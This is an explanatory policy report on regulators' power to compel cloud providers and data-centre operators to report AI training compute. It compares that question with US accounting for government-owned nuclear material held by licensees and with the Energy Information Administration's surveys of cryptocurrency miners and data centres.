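# Regulators' power to compel reporting of compute held by private custodians

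## What regulators need to know about compute, and who holds it

Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies own or rent the chips behind the largest AI models, so a government that wants to know who is training such models depends on what those companies report. Since 2023, legislators and agencies in the United States and the European Union have written or proposed rules requiring these companies to report. Some rules apply to the developer, the company that trains the model, and others to the custodian, the private party that physically holds or operates the hardware, usually a cloud provider or a data-centre operator. Governments faced a similar problem before AI, when they had to account for nuclear material that they owned but private licensees held.

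One reason to involve custodians is that AI firms' reports about themselves may be unreliable. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that authorities see little of advanced AI development because it takes place in private firms, and that these firms have growing incentives to obscure what they report. A cloud provider keeps its own records of the same activity, at least for billing. How much a regulator can learn from them depends on what they contain and what the law lets the regulator do with them.

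### Why the size of a training run serves as a trigger

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the continuous or linked computation that sets them. The system processes a batch of text, images or other data, measures the error in the model's output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current general-purpose ability, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a run is its total FLOP.

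Training compute appeals to regulators partly because it tracks capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, treats it as a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to do better on standard tests. A developer can also estimate the compute a training run will need before starting it, long before anyone can test the finished model, and an outsider can estimate it without understanding how the model works. Large training runs cost so much that few companies attempt them, so a rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute, the reporting threshold, leaves almost all users of cloud services unaffected. The two thresholds that recur in law are 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and 10^26 FLOP, which a US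 executive order of 2023, since revoked, set for reports by developers.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises the proxy, calling the American threshold arbitrary and pointing to developers who train efficiently with little compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, better model designs and more efficient algorithms all raise capability without raising FLOP, and it favours compute as a first filter that leads to closer evaluation. These objections are strong against treating a FLOP count as a measure of danger, but weaker against a duty to report, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. They still matter for reporting, because the regulator never learns of a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold.

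### The chain of holders

Several parties handle or use the chips needed to develop a model. A chip seller ships them, a building owner provides the space and power supply, and a cloud provider installs them and rents out time on them. Sometimes a reseller rents that time in bulk and rents it to others. The developer runs its software on the chips. Each party keeps records for its own business purposes, and those records cover different things.

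| Holder | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Buyer, type and number of chips shipped | Who uses the chips after delivery, and for what |
| Data-centre owner | Tenant, space let, electricity supplied | Whose work runs on the tenant's machines |
| Cloud provider | Customer account, chips allocated, hours, power, network traffic | The customer's code and data, and so the model trained |
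| Reseller | The end customer's account and rented hours | Code and data; anything the customer rents elsewhere |
| Developer | Code, data, and the length and result of each run | Other developers' runs |

The cloud provider's row matters most for compelled reporting, and Heim and colleagues studied it through interviews with providers and the providers' published privacy policies. Providers already hold names, payment details and network addresses, and they log which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours. They also monitor electricity consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. By design, they do not normally retain or inspect code and training data. For a regulator, these records are a better guide to how much hardware was rented than to who rented it, because a customer can fake much of the identifying information but would find it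 very hard to alter the billing record of chips and hours. Resellers make the end user harder still to identify, since the provider's customer of record is then the reseller.

Several companies can be involved in supplying the compute for a model, as they are at a site in Abilene, Texas. According to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), the data centre developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle is the cloud partner, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* (only an expansion fell through, despite the headline) adds that Oracle equips the site with servers built around Nvidia chips, which OpenAI uses to train and deploy models. From their ordinary records, Nvidia could tell a regulator about the sale of the chips, Crusoe about the tenancy, and Oracle about the chips and hours used, but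 none of the three could say which model OpenAI had trained there.

Abilene would not account for all of OpenAI's compute either. Microsoft was once its exclusive cloud provider, and in March 2026 OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development across the United States. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that it leased another campus in August, from a different landlord.

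Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has spread its compute still more widely. It published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists the suppliers it names as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the minimum commitments at $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, over seven to ten years. The trade outlet Forkast also lists a six-year contract for 133 megawatts of capacity in Norway, where an American agency cannot simply send an inspector.

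Ownership and commercial interests both complicate the idea of the custodian as an independent witness. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes companies set up to borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The first such deal raised $35 billion. The legal owner of a chip may therefore be a financing vehicle rather than a cloud company or a developer, and a law that requires "the owner" to report could apply to an entity with no usage records. The prospectus describes Anthropic's cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and Amazon and Google each hold stakes that cost them many billions of dollars. A custodian in that position has reasons to protect its customer, but as a competitor it also has reasons to want to know more about the customer's work than the customer would like to share.

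In some cases the custodian and the developer are the same company. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX, which absorbed the AI company xAI, says it is training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic. Both companies have records of the rented capacity, but only SpaceX has records of the compute used for Grok 5, and there are no invoices from an outside landlord to check them against. Heim and colleagues foresaw this and argued that a company should not escape a reporting scheme by treating its compute as internal supply.

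### Capacity and use

"Compute" can mean capacity, the rate at which a set of chips can work, in operations per second, or use, the total number of operations the chips have performed. A seller or data-centre owner can report capacity, but the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP concern use. Calculating use from capacity requires knowing how long the chips ran and their utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that they achieve in practice. Chips fall short of the peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because machines break down.

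Total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Take a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose it runs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about six times the European threshold, which the cluster passes on its fifteenth day, and a little over 60% of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the same pace, the run would reach the American threshold after about 146 days in total.

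Utilisation is the figure a custodian is least likely to know from its billing records. At 100% utilisation, the same cluster would perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a provider that knows only the chips and days rented can say only that the customer could have crossed 10^26. Crossing that threshold in 90 days would require sustained utilisation of about 65%, well above the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume in one of their examples. They call the product of rented speed and time a "compute budget", and distinguish a theoretical estimate, which assumes a utilisation rate, from an empirical one, which uses measurements from the chips. The theoretical estimate needs no new monitoring and identifies the few customers who could have trained a frontier model, but it cannot establish that any of them did.

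Even an exact total would not show what the operations were for. A customer can use its compute for one large training run, several small ones, or inference (running finished models for users), so the total is only an upper limit on the size of any single run. For example, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) puts the capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip only matched an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days. But Anthropic announced the capacity as a way to serve its subscribers and raise their usage limits, so a regulator who inferred a training run from the size of the contract might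 be wrong.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a developer trains for 90 days on the cluster above, moves the half-finished model to an identical cluster at another provider, and trains for 90 more. The whole run uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold, but each provider has supplied only 6.2 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, so that they can notice a customer computing at frontier speed before the total becomes notable. The rate at which a rule begins to apply is then important. The 2023 order also required reports on clusters themselves, but only above 10^20 operations per second, about five times the peak of the cluster in the example. A company could have reached 10^26 FLOP in under five months on a cluster far below that threshold.

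### How many models cross the thresholds

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed a given compute threshold, because most leading developers do not publish the FLOP used to train their models. The best public list, by Epoch AI, contains 33 models that it estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 others for which it cannot rule that out. Only two of its numerical estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI marks as speculative. The list stops in mid-2025, so its count is a minimum and is probably well below the current total.

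These estimates vary widely in quality. When a developer discloses the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or the chips used and the duration of training, Epoch AI calculates compute from those figures. When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tried on models of known size. For GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model listed at 6.4 × 10^25, an error of that size in either direction gives a range from about 3 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. That whole range is above the European threshold, but only part of it is above the American one, so the estimate can't establish whether the model exceeds the American threshold. Public estimates therefore can't replace a report from someone with the records when a model is near a threshold.

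The number of AI models above given compute thresholds is projected to grow quickly. The statistical model in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 AI models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI expects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, within a range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projection covers only notable models that become public. It also counts each training run once, however many variants a developer derives from it, and a legal regime might count differently. An agency that sized its staff for the two or three reportable models of 2025 would have to hire more people or raise its threshold within a few years. A higher threshold would exempt increasingly capable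 models over time, since more efficient training keeps lowering the compute that a given ability requires.

### Four powers, and the gaps between them

"Regulation" of compute can mean any of four legal powers. An agency may be able to require companies to file reports on a schedule. It may be able to demand documents in a particular case, such as the contracts, invoices and usage logs for one customer. It may be able to inspect a site, so that officials can count chips and read meters. It may also be able to fine a company that fails in its duties, or ask a court to do so.

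Legislatures often grant the powers to collect information, inspect and punish separately. A statistical office may collect figures under a promise of confidentiality that bars their use for punishment. Inspection needs engineers and, in many countries, a warrant or the occupier's consent. An agency that relies on an older law, written for another purpose, gets only the powers in that law. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that two early sets of AI rules, the American executive order and the European AI Act (then still a proposal), had not developed practical ways to check compliance, such as random spot checks. The American order required developers to report their large training runs but didn't settle how the government would verify the reports. It also gave no explicit authority to make a cloud provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might later be used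 maliciously.

All four depend on record keeping. Heim and colleagues distinguish it from reporting, because a provider might hold usage data for years and hand it over only when the law requires. Without a duty to keep the data, a provider could delete it before a regulator demands it.

An enforcement gap exists where there is a duty, or people assume there is, but the regulator cannot detect a breach or cannot act on one. Suppose the developer who splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP between two providers reports nothing. An agency that can only require reports would have no reason to suspect anything. If it could also demand documents, it could add up the two providers' invoices, but only if it knew about the second provider. Inspectors who arrived after the run ended would find the chips, but these might already be in use by another customer. And if the agency did piece the run together but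 had no power to impose penalties, it could do little more than publish what it knew.

Regulators can also miss information when the reporting duty falls on a compute holder that does not have it. If a law requires a cloud provider to report its customers' training runs, the provider must determine which uses of its chips were training runs, and its ordinary records do not show this. It can ask the customer, but this brings back the self-reporting that the duty was supposed to supplement. It can also infer the answer from power use and network traffic, but it will sometimes be wrong.

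## Government-owned nuclear material held by private licensees

Since the 1950s, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and its predecessors have lent or leased uranium and plutonium to companies, colleges and other government agencies for research, medicine and similar projects. The material remains government property, and borrowers must return it at their own expense when the loan ends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not DOE, licenses the borrowers and oversees how they guard and count the material, sharing the work with states that have agreed to take on part of it.

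### One database, filled by the holders

Both agencies rely on the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a database that a contractor runs for them. It has processed holders' reports since 1965, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Improvements to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System* (2008). The database covers two legal classes of material. "Special nuclear material" means plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-235, which in concentrated form could be the main ingredient of a nuclear explosive. "Source material" includes thorium, natural uranium and depleted uranium. Depleted uranium, the residue of enrichment, is toxic but far less of a security concern.

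Holders file two kinds of report. A transaction report records a shipment or a receipt, and both the sender and the receiver have to file one. A status report gives the total that a holder has on a certain date. From the transactions, NMMSS calculates what each holder should have:

Expected balance = previous balance + receipts − shipments ± adjustments

The adjustments cover changes such as radioactive decay and normal processing losses. The database operator compares the expected balance with the holder's own total, and the holder must explain any difference. The NRC calls this reconciliation. The government measures nothing at any stage. The check works because two parties report each transfer and a new count can conflict with an old entry.

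The NRC (2004) estimated that about 1,000 licensees had to report transfers, in most cases of a gram or more of special nuclear material. Only about 170 of them, those authorized to hold more than 350 grams, also had to file regular balances. For the other 830 or so, the database calculated holdings from reported transfers for years, and nobody compared the results with the material the licensees actually had.

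### The 2001 audit

DOE's Inspector General noticed the errors while auditing the department's accounts for 2000, and examined them in *Accounting for Government-Owned Nuclear Materials Provided to Non-Department Domestic Facilities* (2001). At the end of September 2000, more than 300 outside facilities held DOE's material. NMMSS had 1,050 records for domestic licensees, and 180 of them, across 119 locations, showed negative balances of government-owned material.

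Taken literally, a negative balance means that a borrower gave back more than it had received. Officials blamed wrong ownership codes. For example, a company might receive 10 kg of government uranium that someone enters as privately owned, and later ship it out under the correct government code. Its government account would drop to −10 kg and its private account would be 10 kg too high, but no uranium would be missing. The auditors visited one of the licensees and found similar coding errors. The amounts were still large. The negative balances for depleted uranium added up to about 4,220 tonnes, more than the roughly 3,000 tonnes that NMMSS showed at licensees' sites. Those for plutonium came to 2.5 kg, in a system that counts plutonium by the gram. A simple automatic check could have flagged every one of these entries, but the checks in NMMSS did not.

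The database also listed substantial amounts of plutonium, in quantities that remain secret, at two facilities that no longer existed. The NRC knew that one plant's licence had ended in 1993 and that the other facility had held no plutonium since 1996, but the NRC and DOE had no procedure for sharing this information. DOE officials believed that the second site's plutonium had left with the waste when the facility was dismantled, but they had no documents to show this. Neither agency could explain the record for the first site.

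Other material was missing from NMMSS. In 1989 the NRC collected a plutonium-beryllium source, a sealed capsule of the type used for testing and calibration, from an unsecured part of a high school. The school had received it in the 1960s and no longer had a licence for it. School officials did not know it was there. A separate registry of sealed sources had listed the capsule, but the registry closed in 1984 and nobody transferred its records to NMMSS.

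The auditors found no sign that anyone had diverted or misused material. The limited follow-up also pointed to poor bookkeeping. By September 2001 DOE staff had resolved all 35 negative plutonium balances, and an earlier NRC review had traced 108 poorly documented sealed sources and concluded that their holders had disposed of them all properly. Still, this is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because the auditors made only one site visit and did not trust NMMSS enough to draw conclusions from it about quantities or locations.

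### The 2004 write-off

The Inspector General recommended that DOE confirm every balance with the holders and repeat the check on a schedule. The NRC's own Inspector General raised similar concerns in 2003. That year the NRC sent a bulletin asking every licensee with an NMMSS account what it held, and in 2004 the agencies reset the database to match the answers, a process they called "rebaselining".

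When a holder reports less material than the ledger shows, the ledger may be wrong, but the material may also have been lost or stolen. Reconciliation therefore requires someone to explain the difference before removing it, even if there is a case for preferring a fresh count to a ledger full of errors. *The Department's Management of Nuclear Materials Provided to Domestic Licensees* (2009), a follow-up audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, found that DOE had removed differences without this explanation. At just 40 facilities that the auditors examined, DOE had written off 20,580 grams of enriched uranium, 45 grams of plutonium, 5,001 kg of natural uranium and 189,139 kg of depleted uranium based on what the holders reported. Nobody had asked the DOE offices that originally supplied the material where it might have gone.

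DOE's security office defended the write-off, saying that the entries for material at disposal sites had been handled appropriately. Its officials attributed most of the errors to lost records, omissions and changes in the reporting rules. They may well have been right, since much of the material had gone to waste processors. The auditors replied that DOE had deleted entries without knowing what had happened to the material. By changing the ledger to match the holders' answers, DOE had also removed the only figure against which anyone could test those answers.

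The NRC sent inspectors to a sample of licensees, favouring those that had little contact with NMMSS. Under its 2004 instruction, they were to compare the database with the licensee's inventory, then walk through the site and look for each item. They could use a radiation meter to confirm that a container held something radioactive, but they were not to measure how much or ask staff to open it. NMMSS recorded only total weights for each type of material, with no serial numbers, so inspectors could not match a particular capsule to an entry. The check also left out materials that only DOE's rules covered, such as government-owned americium and tritium. It included depleted uranium only if a treaty with another country required the United States to track it.

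### What auditors found in the follow-up

By September 2007, the number of facilities with DOE's material had fallen to 101. The Inspector General's staff reviewed 40 of them, visiting some and collecting data from the rest. For 15 of the 40, DOE either had an inaccurate account of its material or had written off large quantities without knowing enough about where they went. The auditors chose the 40 by judgement, not at random, so the result does not give a national error rate.

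Waste processors accounted for many of the doubtful entries. Those the auditors visited could not confirm whether they still had, or had disposed of, 6,711 grams of special nuclear material and 35,269 kg of natural and depleted uranium. One had an entry for 6,000 kg of depleted uranium that had arrived nearly ten years earlier. Its staff said the uranium would no longer be there because they processed waste, but they could not show where it had gone. The DOE programme that had been responsible for the uranium did not know where it had gone or why the programme had sent it to the processor.

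One manufacturing company disputed how much of the depleted uranium on its premises belonged to DOE. NMMSS listed 533 kg as DOE's, but the company accepted only 13 kg and reported the rest of its depleted uranium as privately owned. Settling the disagreement would have required finding the original loan and purchase papers, because weighing the uranium would not show who owned it.

In 1986 one college transferred a plutonium-beryllium source of 32 grams to another, but neither the transfer nor the receipt was recorded in NMMSS. The first college confirmed the transfer when asked in 2001. The database contractor prepared an entry to remove the source from that college's account, but an error kept it there until 2004, and nobody added it to the second college's account. The auditors found the source in a storage area at the second college, where it had been for over 20 years without DOE monitoring.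 NMMSS was still not tracking it in July 2008, after the auditors had found it.

### Why the errors lasted

Different reporting thresholds explain some of the errors in DOE's records. A college whose only special nuclear material was a 32-gram source had no duty to send the NRC an annual balance, because the threshold was 350 grams. DOE wanted every reportable kilogram of depleted uranium it owned recorded in NMMSS, but the NRC required reports mainly for uranium under treaty obligations, so a company could follow all the NRC's rules and still leave DOE's records wrong. NRC staff also found that small holders, which rarely shipped anything and never had to file a balance, forgot about NMMSS over time.

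Many transfers were also recorded on only one side. DOE usually reported sending material to waste processors, but often nobody reported its later disposal. The processors' recorded balances therefore grew, even though the material may have been buried, sold or returned to DOE. When the database contractor tried to correct the college's account, it too dealt with only one side of the transfer.

Regular confirmation would have revealed many of these errors, whatever their cause. DOE formally required it in August 2006, almost five years after the first audit, but had neither carried out nor scheduled a round by the time of the second audit. Repeated reorganisations had left no office responsible for some of the material. Several licensees wanted to return material, one of them after storing it unused for more than 30 years, but did not know whom to ask.

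### Who had the power to check

In their comments on the 2009 audit, DOE officials said the department had no authority to confirm inventories on site. They suggested that future contracts could spell out what borrowers had to report. The DOE Office of Inspector General answered that DOE owned the material and was responsible for it. It added that regulations already required the department to obtain a written statement from each licensee every year, verifying that the licensee still had the material and that the NMMSS record was correct.

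The officials and the auditor could both be right, since the officials meant the power to enter a building and the auditor meant the power to send a letter. DOE had not consistently used the power it had, so the lack of a stronger one is a poor excuse for most of the errors. A yearly letter to the first college would probably have revealed the missing source in 1987, since the college readily explained the transfer when someone finally asked. The manufacturer would presumably have disputed the 533 kg figure just as quickly.

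The officials' point matters more for material that a holder has forgotten or wants to hide. Letters go to the holder listed in the database, so the second college would not have received one about the source. A high school that does not know it has a plutonium capsule will answer honestly that it has none. In such cases someone has to inspect the site, as the auditors did at the second college. New contract terms would not have helped much either, because many of the problems involved loans made decades earlier.

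The NRC had inspectors and stronger inspection powers than DOE, but it had less need for the information. It had little reason to send inspectors to look for small quantities, and its rules did not cover all the materials DOE needed to count. DOE officials had pointed out in 2001 that the NRC also had to consider the burden that extra reporting would put on commercial facilities.

### What changed in 2009

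The NRC's new rules took effect on 1 January 2009, a few weeks before the second audit came out. They dealt with several of the causes directly.

| Subject | Before 2009 | From January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual balance of special nuclear material | Only licensees with permission to hold more than 350 g | Any licensee that has 1 g or more, or had it in the previous period |
| Transfer of 1 g or more of special nuclear material | Sender and receiver report; most deadlines appear only in guidance | Sender reports by the end of the next working day, receiver within 10 days |
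| On-site adjustment of 1 g or more | No general duty to report | Holder reports it, at the latest with its physical inventory |
| Difference between the holder's balance and NMMSS | Reconciliation is customary, with no explicit duty | Holder must resolve it within 30 days of notice from the NRC |
| Annual balance of source material under treaty obligations | Only licensees with permission to hold more than 1,000 kg | Any licensee that has 1 kg or more |

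The lower threshold for special nuclear material required about 200 more licensees to report. NRC staff had considered values between 1 and 350 grams, but any of these would have left some holders with no regular duty to report. They rejected anything below a gram because licensees might have needed new measuring techniques. The NRC admitted that the gram quantities at most small sites did not seem to pose much of a security problem, but without reports it could not be sure that the database matched what the sites held. It reduced other paperwork by dropping a duplicate form for exports, which cut those reports from about 3,400 a year to 1,700.

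If these rules had been in force in 1986, the second college would have had to declare its 32 grams of plutonium by the following March. NMMSS records would have shown none, and the college would have had 30 days to explain the difference. This assumes that someone at the college knew about the source and the duty to report it.

The new rules extended to source material without treaty obligations only when a licensee used it in certain processes, such as enrichment, so the NRC's annual reports could still omit ordinary government-owned depleted uranium in storage. Depleted uranium was by far the heaviest item in the 2004 write-off. DOE management expected the new rules to satisfy the Inspector General's recommendation to confirm balances, but the auditors warned that DOE would have to supplement the rules.

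The NRC was stricter about waste. When one company objected to returning thousands of waste drums to its active inventory, the agency replied that drums could contain kilograms of special nuclear material and that not knowing their contents was a safety and security concern. It exempts companies licensed to bury radioactive waste from reporting and reconciling the contents of their disposal accounts.

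### Later audits at home

The one-gram threshold is still in the current regulations published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal rules. In 2003 the NRC's Inspector General recommended periodic inspections of licensees' accounting, including checks of the material itself. In *Status of Recommendations* (2018), that office still listed the recommendation as unfinished and complained of "extremely slow progress". The NRC had met two of the recommendation's three conditions by 2006, but it had yet to finish documenting how it would use risk to decide on inspections. Its staff had tied finishing that work to a wider revision of the accounting regulations.

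The revision never came into force because the NRC's commissioners rejected the final draft in April 2019 and, in *Staff Requirements* (2019), told staff to stop work on it. *NRC Terminates Long-Running Rulemaking on Special Nuclear Material Accounting* (Schneidmiller, 2019) reported that the vote was unanimous and ended a decade-long, multimillion-dollar effort.

Audits of the NRC's work at large fuel plants, which hold far more material under stricter accounting rules, gave mixed results. In 2009 its Inspector General examined inspections at Category I facilities, which handle the material most useful for weapons. *Audit of NRC's Material Control and Accounting Security Measures* described the programme as "at risk", partly because its procedures did not set clear priorities. The Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Material Control and Accounting Inspection Program* (2021),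 which covered three plants making ordinary reactor fuel, was more favourable. The auditors judged the programme generally effective, and found no missed inspections between 2015 and 2020 and no significant trend in violations.

They were less satisfied with staffing. The number of qualified accounting inspectors in the responsible regional office had fallen by about 38% between 2016 and 2020, and the NRC was moving from annual inspections to one every two years. Communication between headquarters and the region had depended heavily on one employee, who retired and was not replaced. The region sometimes received changes to a plant's accounting plan that headquarters did not know about, so the two offices could be working from different versions. None of this had yet led to a serious failure at the three plants. The plants' record suggests that regular inspection can work where a few large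 sites hold most of the material, but it is little guide to the small holders that caused DOE so much trouble.

### Material sent abroad

The United States has also exported nuclear material under agreements that limit what recipients may do with it. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DOE, the NRC and the State Department could not fully account for this material. When Congress asked for an account in the early 1990s, US agencies had been able to verify the location of 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg of exported highly enriched uranium, or less than 7%.

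Most of the agreements let the United States request inventory information, but the agencies had not done so systematically. They reconciled records every year with five partners, although 27 agreements were in force. The agreements gave American officials no specific right to visit sites and check security, so they needed permission to visit. Teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that countries met international security guidelines about half the time.

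DOE officials told the GAO that they believed more than 10,000 kg of the unverified uranium was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, and was adequately protected. The GAO still recommended annual reconciliation with every partner. The three agencies replied that this was unnecessary, but the GAO maintained that its recommendations could help the United States account for its material abroad.

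## Energy agencies' surveys of cryptocurrency miners and data centres

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, tried to make cryptocurrency mining companies report on their machines so that it could learn how much electricity mining used. Miners run specialised computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle and earn new coins for correct ones. Utility Dive reported EIA's preliminary estimate that mining took between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. That range was wide enough to give the agency good reason to ask the miners themselves.

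The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". Senator Warren's office quoted that phrase to the agency in a March 2026 letter. A company that ignores a mandatory EIA survey risks civil penalties and criminal fines under the Act.

According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Second EIA Survey Extension Being Pushed With Open Comment Period*, the miners' form, EIA-862, asked for the price of a miner's power, the amount available under contract, the amount drawn, and the number, age, power draw and hashrate of the machines. Hashrate is the number of guesses a machine makes per second, so EIA would have learned each miner's computing capacity as well as its electricity use.

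### The Paperwork Reduction Act

A federal agency with the power to demand answers still needs permission to send out the form. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must first get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. This applies even to voluntary surveys. The ordinary route has four steps:

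1. The agency drafts the form and estimates how many hours it will take to fill in.
2. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments for 60 days.
3. It revises the form if necessary, sends it to OMB and publishes a second notice, which gives the public 30 days to comment to OMB.
4. OMB decides. If it approves the form, it issues a control number that is valid for up to three years.

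The government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid control number, so the penalties in the 1974 Act can be enforced only if OMB approves the form. EIA sought this approval for a survey of manufacturers in 2026. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* opened the 60-day comment period, and EIA (2026) published the second notice about three months later, in May.

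An agency can skip the public comments and collect data for up to 180 days if it persuades OMB that it cannot wait, for example because the delay would probably lead to public harm. EIA used this emergency route to survey the miners. The price of Bitcoin was rising, which encouraged mining, and a cold snap had pushed up demand for electricity. In the Federal Register, EIA argued that more mining and a stressed power system created uncertainty that "could contribute to public harm during an unexpected event".

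EIA applied on 24 January 2024, and OMB approved the survey two days later. In its request, EIA estimated that each company would need half an hour a month, or 246 hours for all companies over the 180 days. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) says the agency surveyed 82 mining companies, which matches EIA's total if each company filed six monthly reports.

### The miners' lawsuit

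The first answers were due on 23 February. The day before, the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in federal court in Texas. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) reports their claims that the agencies had broken the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. They also disputed that there was an emergency, arguing that miners are among the first customers to cut their electricity use in a cold snap. EIA's wording did little to answer them, because it described harm that might follow some future event without explaining why three months of public comment would make that harm more likely.

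On 23 February the court issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, which barred EIA from requiring answers from Riot or the council's members and from collecting the survey's data. It also required the agency to lock away any answers it already had. The court called the half-hour estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading", according to Southeast Texas Record's *Texas federal judge blocks Dep’t of Energy’s demand for cryptocurrency mining data*. The order was to last 14 days, according to NCLA (2024), the legal group that represented the miners, and the court scheduled a fuller hearing for 28 February.

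EIA ended the emergency collection before the hearing. Mancini (2024), a senior OMB official, told the court in a declaration that EIA wrote to OMB on 26 February to end it, and that OMB agreed the same day. DeCarolis (2024), then EIA's administrator, declared that the agency would tell the companies they no longer had to answer and would continue with the ordinary procedure. That procedure had begun on 9 February, when EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) invited comments on a regular survey of miners. Under the settlement of 1 March, EIA agreed to destroy the data it had received and to use public notice and comment for any similar survey.

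The court stopped EIA over its use of the emergency procedure. Neither the order nor the settlement rejected the agency's power to compel miners to report their energy use, and if EIA had followed the ordinary procedure from the start, it could probably have had an enforceable survey by the summer of 2024. The miners had also complained that some questions asked for proprietary data, but no judge ruled on whether the 1974 Act covers details of the machines. A count of chips seems defensible, since the chips use most of the electricity. EIA would find it much harder to justify asking which customer had trained which model.

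Later in 2024 the agency announced a second attempt to survey miners, this time with public comment, as Earthjustice's *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey* reported.

### From voluntary pilots to a national survey

EIA approached data centres more cautiously, launching three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026. It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies operating data centres in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* quotes EIA's new administrator, Tristan Abbey, who expected the pilots to produce a "patchwork quilt" of information before a main survey.

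The agency ran the pilots under a generic clearance, which is advance approval from OMB for a series of small studies. This one required the answers to be voluntary, and a company with ten sites in Virginia could describe one of them or none. The pilots covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling and some measures of the servers. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, EIA (2026) said the pilots would show which questions produced good data. The agency planned a second set of pilots in at least three more states, to finish by the end of September, and then a mandatory survey. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centres.

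EIA published its proposal for a national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go every year to data centres whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt (MW). EIA expects 1,400 responses taking 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. It had estimated half an hour for each monthly response to the miners' form, and may have allowed more time for the new survey because of the court's criticism.

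Comments close on 26 January 2027. A second notice and another 30 days of comment must follow, so OMB cannot approve the form before late February. EIA intends to run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026. Voltgrid News found nothing in the notice about whether companies would have to answer, despite the plan in the April letter, so as of December 2026 a data-centre operator faced no penalty for giving EIA no information.

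Even a mandatory survey would be of limited use to an AI regulator. EIA plans to publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics that bars agencies from disclosing identifiable answers for non-statistical purposes without the respondent's consent. If another agency wanted the names and sizes of the twenty largest sites to inspect them, EIA would have to refuse.

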